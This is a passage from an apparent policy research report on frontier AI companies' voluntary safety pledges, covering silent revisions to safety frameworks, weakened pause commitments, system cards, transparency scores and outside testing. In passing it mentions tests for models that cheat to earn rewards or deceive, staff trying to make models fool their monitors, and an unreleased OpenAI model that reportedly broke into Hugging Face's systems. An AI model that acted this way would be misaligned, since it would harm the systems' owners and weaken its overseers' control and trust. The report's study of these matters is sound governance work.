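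Wang and colleagues reply that companies control what they publish, so they can raise their own scores. They add that each indicator on protecting model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without endangering security. Stelling and colleagues say that they chose practices a company ought to document in public. These are good arguments for more disclosure, but a company may still have run a test that it did not document publicly. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the institute's grades do not certify that a particular model is safe to use.

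The scorers also have aims of their own. The institute's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it would be safe. A company can lose marks on both and still test its models thoroughly. The institute responds that outside experts without conflicts of interest assign the grades, but this only partly addresses the problem because the institute picks both the experts and the indicators.

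SaferAI's researchers disclose a more specific conflict of interest. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. People who know a marking scheme can help a company do well on it, so G42's score deserves a closer check than the others.

Some of the index's indicators give companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU's voluntary code of practice. A study that used the overall grades to test whether signatories behave better would find a link partly because signing counts towards the grade.

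The Future of Life Institute says it also wants its index to change company conduct by creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If a company publishes more about its tests after a poor grade, the grade may have caused the change and the pledge may have had no effect. The scorecards are therefore a confounder when estimating the effect of pledges.

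## Version histories of safety frameworks

A scorecard grades a framework as it stood on one date, but the company can revise it at any time. Stelling and colleagues' score for Anthropic, for example, covers promises that the company has since replaced. Scoring each new version would not fully solve the problem, because a company could add a promise about reporting, drop one about testing and end up with the same total. Checking whether a particular promise lasted requires tracking it from one version to the next.

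Version histories also help show whether companies comply with the Seoul commitments. Signatories are required to announce and explain changes to their frameworks, so it matters whether a company told readers about a change, as well as whether the change weakened the framework.

### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to measure this. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes. Some companies published a changelog and others an announcement. Anthropic sometimes published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

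Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had each issued only one numbered or dated version of their safety framework. The other seven companies had revised theirs at least once, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, however firmly or weakly. Zhu looked for each older commitment in the newer text and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Commitments with no earlier counterpart were recorded as added. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

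A change was "material" if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not. If a company strengthened one aspect of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

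### The silent revision rate

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu classified the change as announced. If the company mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance, Zhu classified it as partially announced, and if the company did not mention the subject at all, as silent.

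The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision contained 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced three, partially announced five and left 13 unmentioned. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 86% (18 of 21). The lenient rate, which counts only unmentioned changes, is 62% (13 of 21). One partially announced change concerned how often Microsoft would discuss improving the framework. Microsoft described it in the changelog as "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could learn that the interval had doubled from six months to twelve only by comparing the two versions.

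Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, 64% of material changes were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The table combines xAI's four revisions, for which Zhu found no account.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
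| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
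| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Longer accounts were not necessarily more informative. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was more than 14,000 words long, yet two-thirds of the changes were silent under the strict standard. Google DeepMind's account of its April 2026 revision was 358 words long and had the lowest rate of silent changes under that standard. Companies that listed more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Redlines work better than prose accounts. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's five redlined revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose did not identify two of them.

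### More weakening than strengthening

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, which this figure excludes. If every addition counted as a strengthening, that share would fall to just under half of all material changes.

Some companies removed or loosened commitments that directly affect testing. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for deeper testing of its models. In the second version, it kept only a clause that lets it decide whether outside evaluation is warranted, and it did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later dropped both the number and the dates, and announced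 that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a benchmark test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. People who write changelogs may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, but that would not make weakenings more silent than strengthenings. Organisations may also advertise what they add and talk less about what they loosen, which fits the pattern better. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

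The gap nearly disappears under the lenient standard, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they were more likely to be vague about weakenings.

Companies sometimes changed a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such changes, most of them trivial. In one, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covered. The framework then covered only models that exceeded the frontier, although the Seoul commitments also cover models that match it. This is one of the clearest mismatches between a framework and the company's pledge, and a scorer who relied on version numbers would have missed it.

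Whether silent changes breach the Seoul commitments depends on how much detail companies must disclose about their changes. Most of the companies in the table complied if a general announcement with reasons is enough, but most fell short if readers must be able to tell which promises changed. xAI's four revisions are hard to defend under either interpretation, since Zhu found no published explanation for any of them.

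### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model from Anthropic did the first round of coding, following a written codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Claude models also did the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu, who held the hypothesis being tested, also wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases. The use of Claude is a further reason to want human coders, because 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silence rates come from Anthropic's own revisions.

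In the checks, the models agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced a change or only partially announced it, and agreement between two models that coded a sample fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate was steadier than the lenient rate when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, moving from 67% to 64% while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. But the strict rate depends on the unit of text, and falls to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments.

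The finding that most changes were weakenings looks more secure. The share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, and is 70% when commitments that moved in both directions are excluded. But the study covers only twelve pairs of versions and doesn't compare them with how companies in other industries revise their voluntary standards. It also cannot isolate the effect of signing the Seoul commitments, because all twelve developers have signed them, some of them after the summit.

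A weaker text also does not necessarily mean weaker testing. Anthropic, for example, dropped a rule that required a full assessment once a model passed a certain increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements. It replaced the rule with risk reports every three to six months. Zhu codes this as a weakening because the capability trigger disappeared, but the company may test just as often. Evidence of what a company does has to come from sources other than version histories, which show only what it is still willing to promise.

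### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The best-known revision is to the central promise of the first safety framework, in which Anthropic undertook in 2023 to pause the development or deployment of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024, it softened this promise to say that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, which instead emphasised that the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A narrower promise to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place remained until 2026.

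Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise too. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include providing strong evidence that a dangerous model's risks are under control, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its new promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and depend on competitors:

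- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

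Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is level with Anthropic. Competition would put the most pressure on safety in that situation, which is the one the company says it wants to prepare for. Anthropic may then go ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger other companies have already created. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report.

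Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". It considered defining the future requirements loosely enough to meet easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

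An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers still regarded the revised policy as a broken promise, and some concluded that such commitments were worth nothing.

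Anthropic had always said that it would update the policy, and it announced this change. Zhu codes the removal of the pause commitment as announced. But people outside the company valued the commitment because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be hardest, so nobody will learn whether it would have paused.

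The revision did add some kinds of disclosure. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports, with an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and will grade its own progress, though it describes these goals as "not hard commitments". The company says its earlier, binding requirements led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, replacing requirements with goals could weaken its safeguards even if it publishes more.

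Anthropic's own policy conflicts with the Seoul commitments if the company develops a model whose risks exceed its threshold and it cannot contain them. The commitments require it to stop, but under its policy it has promised to stop only if its competitors are either well behind or well protected. Because the commitments let each company set its own threshold, Anthropic could avoid the contradiction by defining its threshold as the risk its model adds to that of models rivals have already released. The limit would then loosen whenever a rival released something dangerous.

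### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had introduced a similar idea ten months earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development.

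The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

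These conditions are stricter than an unqualified right to match competitors, and the public acknowledgement would give outsiders something to check. But two of them become easier to satisfy as the rival behaves worse. If a dangerous capability is already widely available, another model with it may add little to the overall risk. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still be more protective. Google DeepMind has also changed its framework to let it consider competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. So all three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit now have some provision of this kind.

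The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its safeguards if the remaining risk stays below its threshold, whatever its competitors do. The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its framework is therefore compatible with them if OpenAI reduces safeguards it no longer needs, but not if it accepts a level of risk it had previously called intolerable. These cases are hard to tell apart because the clause's test of "overall risk" compares the world with and without OpenAI's change, rather than measuring the model against a fixed limit.

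In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical level, its framework's highest, in an upcoming model, Astra. For such a model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the rewrite eleven days after the announcement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing as ailabwatch had called the 2025 version better than its predecessor but underspecified.

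In the meantime, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, according to its *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model with stronger safeguards.

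If the new security requirements count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI followed the rule and was entitled to resume work that met them. Otherwise, it should have stopped all development of Astra. In either case, OpenAI accepted real delays under a framework that had mostly weakened in Zhu's comparison, and it did not cite a competitor as a reason to proceed. The Seoul promise may have had little to do with the delays. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this gave OpenAI its own reason to slow down.

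## System cards and transparency scores since 2023

System cards are better evidence of testing than safety frameworks because they report what developers did, not just what they promised. They also correspond directly to the public reports pledged in the White House commitments.

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard summary of a model's uses, performance and limits, and several developers had adopted some version of it by the time governments began asking for one. The existence of a card is therefore weak evidence that the pledges had an effect. Changes in when cards appear and what they contain are more useful evidence.

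### Five developers before and after the pledges

The table compares flagship releases from before 21 July 2023, when the first companies signed the White House commitments, with later ones from the same developers.

| Developer | Release | When the documentation appeared | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | Same day | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | Same day | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
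| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Same day | Cyberattacks, at OpenAI's highest risk level; alignment |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Same day | Mainly bias, dishonesty and harmful requests |
| Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Same day | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomy |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Card dated 1 September | Biology and cybersecurity among the high-risk areas |
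| Google | PaLM 2, May 2023 | Same day, in a technical report | Mainly toxicity and bias |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Six pages after three weeks, a longer report after three months | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception (in the longer report) |
| Google | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Same month | Google's own list of severe risks |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | Same day, in a technical report | Crime, hate and unqualified advice; weapons, briefly |
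| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | A brief card, no technical report | Weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| xAI | No model before November 2023 | – | – |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | Nothing on risks | None |
| xAI | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Same month | Misuse of dual-use knowledge, resistance to attacks |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all documented their flagship models on the day of release before they had signed any commitments. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came out months before the White House event. Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out within two weeks of it, when the companies presumably knew what they were about to sign. A pledge could therefore do little to make these four companies publish documentation sooner, and by 2025 Google had become less prompt. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and released Grok 3 nine months later without publishing anything about its risks.

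The subject matter changed more. In 2023 Anthropic and Google reported mostly on bias, toxicity and harmful answers. Two years later, every developer in the table except xAI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and xAI began to do so later in 2025. The pledges could be expected to have roughly this effect, since the White House text covers both dangers, but the models had also become more dangerous. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that several companies had by then said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough to release a model. Such a company has reason to test for those risks whether or not it has signed a pledge.

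Outside testing already appeared in system cards before the pledges. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI described how the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

By late 2025, developers' system cards differed so much in content that readers could not compare them to find out which model was most dangerous. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared five of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, with red-teaming by several outside organisations and tests for deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system as a whole, and included investigations of whether the model cheated to earn rewards in training. xAI's card concentrated on whether Grok 4.1 refused harmful requests and withstood attempts to get round its safeguards.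 Meta's card covered Llama 4's environmental footprint and ways of compressing the model.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still published promptly. OpenAI had said before Astra's release that it would publish the test results in the card at launch, and its *Safety overview* (2026) appeared that day, 3 September. The overview explains that Astra is rated Critical for cyber capabilities because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

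Both companies now publicly log revisions to their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 opens with a list of changes made two days after publication, most of them small, such as fixes to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI (2026) updated Astra's card on 22 September with results from revised alignment tests, and a week later added an appendix on Dots, its always-on agents. These logs are more transparent than the framework revisions that Zhu studied, where companies often did not mention changes.

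The comparison ends in 2025 for Google, Meta and xAI. The closest evidence for 2026 is the summer index from the Future of Life Institute, which graded all three below Anthropic on information sharing.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the charge of a broken promise

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a late system card. On 25 March 2025 the company made the model free for anyone to use without publishing any safety results. Google said the model beat competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak for the pledges to apply.

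On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch, which one AI governance expert called "meager". A longer report came in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

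On 29 August a cross-party group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, lists 63 signatories, among them the former defence secretary Lord Browne. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Their case rested on paragraph VIII, the promise to disclose any part that outsiders play. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed in every meaningful sense. They asked Google to do three things:

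- define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". According to Google, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received the model only after its public release.

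The charge of lateness is weaker than it looks, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model and does not require a model card. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. When journalists asked in the spring whether the institute had taken part, Google would not confirm it, and the card contained no substantive detail about external evaluations. The answer came five months after release, although paragraph VIII sets no time limit for a company to explain itself.

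The White House commitment to publish a report applies better to the missing card. It has no deadline either, but a report is much less useful if it comes out after the public has started using the model. Fortune also assessed the lack of a card against the G7 code's call for public reporting.

Google published its card late despite the pledges, but its critics could quote them, and Google referred to them in its response. Google had promised the longer report in May and published it two months before the parliamentarians wrote their letter, so it is hard to credit the letter with the report. The only new fact to emerge around the time of the letter was the institute's involvement.

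### Other gaps, and models that never get a card

Three more releases from 2025 drew similar complaints. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to Nolan, and no technical report followed. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that xAI released Grok 4 without a card. OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", since the company's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many tests.

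OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 is sound under the July version of the White House pledge, which covers only models that surpass the industry frontier. This scope leaves out models that businesses buy and build products on, as they did with GPT-4.1, even though a model need not be the best available to cause harm. Google did not use this defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the pledge did cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not repeat these lapses with their flagship models of September 2026. By then researchers had turned to a different gap, the lack of disclosure about models that developers use internally before release or never release at all. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that there is no standard way to report on such models, although companies increasingly rely on them to write code, generate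 training data and carry out AI research. A flawed model used this way could damage its successors before anyone outside the company had heard of it.

They propose that developers disclose, among other things:

- how internal models differ in ability from the public ones
- whether they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
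- whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors

The White House pledge does not require these disclosures, but companies have made some of them voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, and disclosed a large jump in its hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased. They accept that full disclosure could expose trade secrets or help someone evade the safeguards, so they suggest publishing high-level summaries and sharing the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders.

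### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford and other universities, applies the same 100 yes-or-no indicators to every company it scores in a given year, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking that comes with comparing single releases. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a company's flagship foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products), the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the third and latest edition, from December 2025.

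| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 |

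(In places the 2025 paper gives Meta 28 and Anthropic 43, but only the figures in the table reproduce its published average.)

Much of the rise and fall in the average scores comes from changes in method. In 2023 the researchers collected what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had not disclosed before. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's improvement to these disclosures.

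In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from older ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index and averaged about 22, while some of the previous year's better performers dropped out. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of 55 to 49, so the change in companies accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop. The 6-point fall among those nine partly reflects the tougher indicators.

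Scores also depend on who writes the report. Seven companies prepared their own in 2025, and the researchers wrote the other six from public sources. The researchers' reports scored about half as much on average, partly because only a company can add unpublished facts. Anthropic and Mistral switched from company-written to researcher-written reports between editions, which may account for some of their decline. Companies that replied to their draft scores also tended to gain points, and their replies raised the average by almost ten points. The total score therefore measures a company's willingness to engage with the index as well as its general openness.

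Some of the lower scores still reflect reduced disclosure. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. In GPT-4's system card, it explained how reviewers and automated systems caught users who broke its rules and what penalties followed, but the index's researchers found only one sentence on the subject in o3's card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) links the lower scores to Llama 4's missing technical report and Google's delays with Gemini 2.5.

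Companies have also become less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said that this sort of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. The paper names nine companies that refused or never replied, and all but Baidu had signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Neither pledge requires companies to complete an academic questionnaire, but the list does not suggest that signing reflects a general commitment to openness.

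Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the five Frontier Model Forum members scored in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their average score out of 100 was 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. All five had signed the White House commitments before the first edition came out in October 2023. The index therefore has no scores from before the pledge, which limits its use for estimating any effect of the pledge.

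The total scores are a weak measure of safety testing, because only 14 of the 100 indicators concern a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it is one of the Seoul signatories that never published a full safety framework for severe risks. It earned much of its lead by disclosing its training data, computing power and costs, which the pledges barely cover.

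### Published results, unpublished methods

The indicators on testing are more revealing than the totals. They give a common measure for the five developers' flagships of 2025.

| Disclosed in 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
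| Names of outside risk evaluators under contract | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| How well the safeguards work | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | No | No | No | No | No |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability results and only four published risk results at release. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since a good capability score helps sell a model, while a candid account of its risks could help someone sue the company. The White House signatories promised to disclose both, but they disclosed capabilities more often than risks. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their scores for the White House pledge.

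Almost no developers published enough for an outsider to repeat their tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No developer disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

A much larger study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It gathered about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the answer length limit. Where a developer and an outside body had both reported on the same test, the outside bodies supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Some of that gap may arise because the database could miss settings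 that a developer mentions only in the text of a long card.

These details matter because small differences in set-up can change a score. In the same data, when more than one organisation reported a comparable result, the figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Such checks are rare because only one organisation reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs.

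Full reproducibility is a harsh standard for the most dangerous subjects, where publishing the details could be irresponsible, a risk acknowledged in the White House text. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test. IBM's reproducible risk test covers subjects such as discrimination, violence and substance abuse, where publication does much less harm.

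To address this problem, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in 2025. It initially covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A developer following the standard explains which threat the test relates to, how it built and graded the questions, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full ability, how the model's score compares with human experts' scores, and what it concluded about the risk. The developer can do this without publishing the whole test.

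A system card might report that a model correctly answered 60% of a set of questions about laboratory problems in virology. That score would be alarming if trained virologists scored 20%, but much less so if they scored 90%. It would mean little in either case if the testers used a version of the model that refused many of the questions. STREAM calls for the details needed to interpret such a score, including how human experts performed and which version of the model was tested.

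The standard is voluntary, and it covers how a company describes a test but not the quality of the test, so a developer could meet it while reporting a weak test. Reuel and colleagues classify it as covering only part of what a reader needs to interpret a result. They also note that most proposals of this kind have not been put into practice, partly because filling in another form duplicates work that developers already do for their cards.

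### Why a longer card is not proof of more testing

System cards have become much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages and the one for its successor to more than 200, while the card Google first published for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six. For the leading developers, the added length probably reflects more testing to some extent, because the newer cards describe kinds of tests that did not exist in 2023.

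But system cards also get longer for other reasons. One card may cover two versions of a model, as Anthropic's do, or gain an appendix when the company builds a new product on the same model. Cards also include results on coding and office work, which serve partly as advertising, and Anthropic's include assessments of the model's own welfare. A company may also describe an old test at greater length without testing anything new.

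Companies' answers for the transparency index became longer between 2024 and 2025, while most of their scores fell. Some of the additional text explained why the company would not answer. Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged 30 gaps and sometimes gave a more specific reason, for instance that figures on computing power might help competitors work out its methods.

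Counting the topics in a card has a similar weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a card, and 75% of the cards had something specific on safety. About half contained words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But the safety sections often only warned that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how it was tested or when its safeguards failed. A model's popularity was unrelated to how well its developer documented it.

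Mamirov and colleagues had three language models judge whether each of a list of topics was absent, mentioned or described in detail in a model's public documentation. xAI scored near 80%, whereas the transparency index had given it 14 out of 100. The two studies looked at different versions of Grok, and the index covers topics, such as energy use and customers, that count for little or nothing in the automated score. Red-teaming results make up only 1% of the automated score, a third as much as a general overview of the model, so a company could score very well without having red-teamed anything.

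A sparse system card also doesn't show that a developer did little testing. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and if so, its six-page card was a poor record of that work. Similarly, a company may have run tests for years and begun to publish the results only after signing a pledge. Its cards would then grow longer even though the pledge had not changed its testing.

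## Outside testing and how developers responded

Outside evaluators can check the claims in a developer's system card and look for dangers the developer missed, but they need its cooperation for much of this work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluators on a spectrum from contractors to fully independent researchers, who have no conflict of interest and can react quickly to new problems. Independent researchers usually have to wait until a model is public to test it. Before release, most outside testers are contractors, non-profits such as METR, or government institutes, working at the developer's invitation.

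### Terms of access

Companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). They usually set the terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

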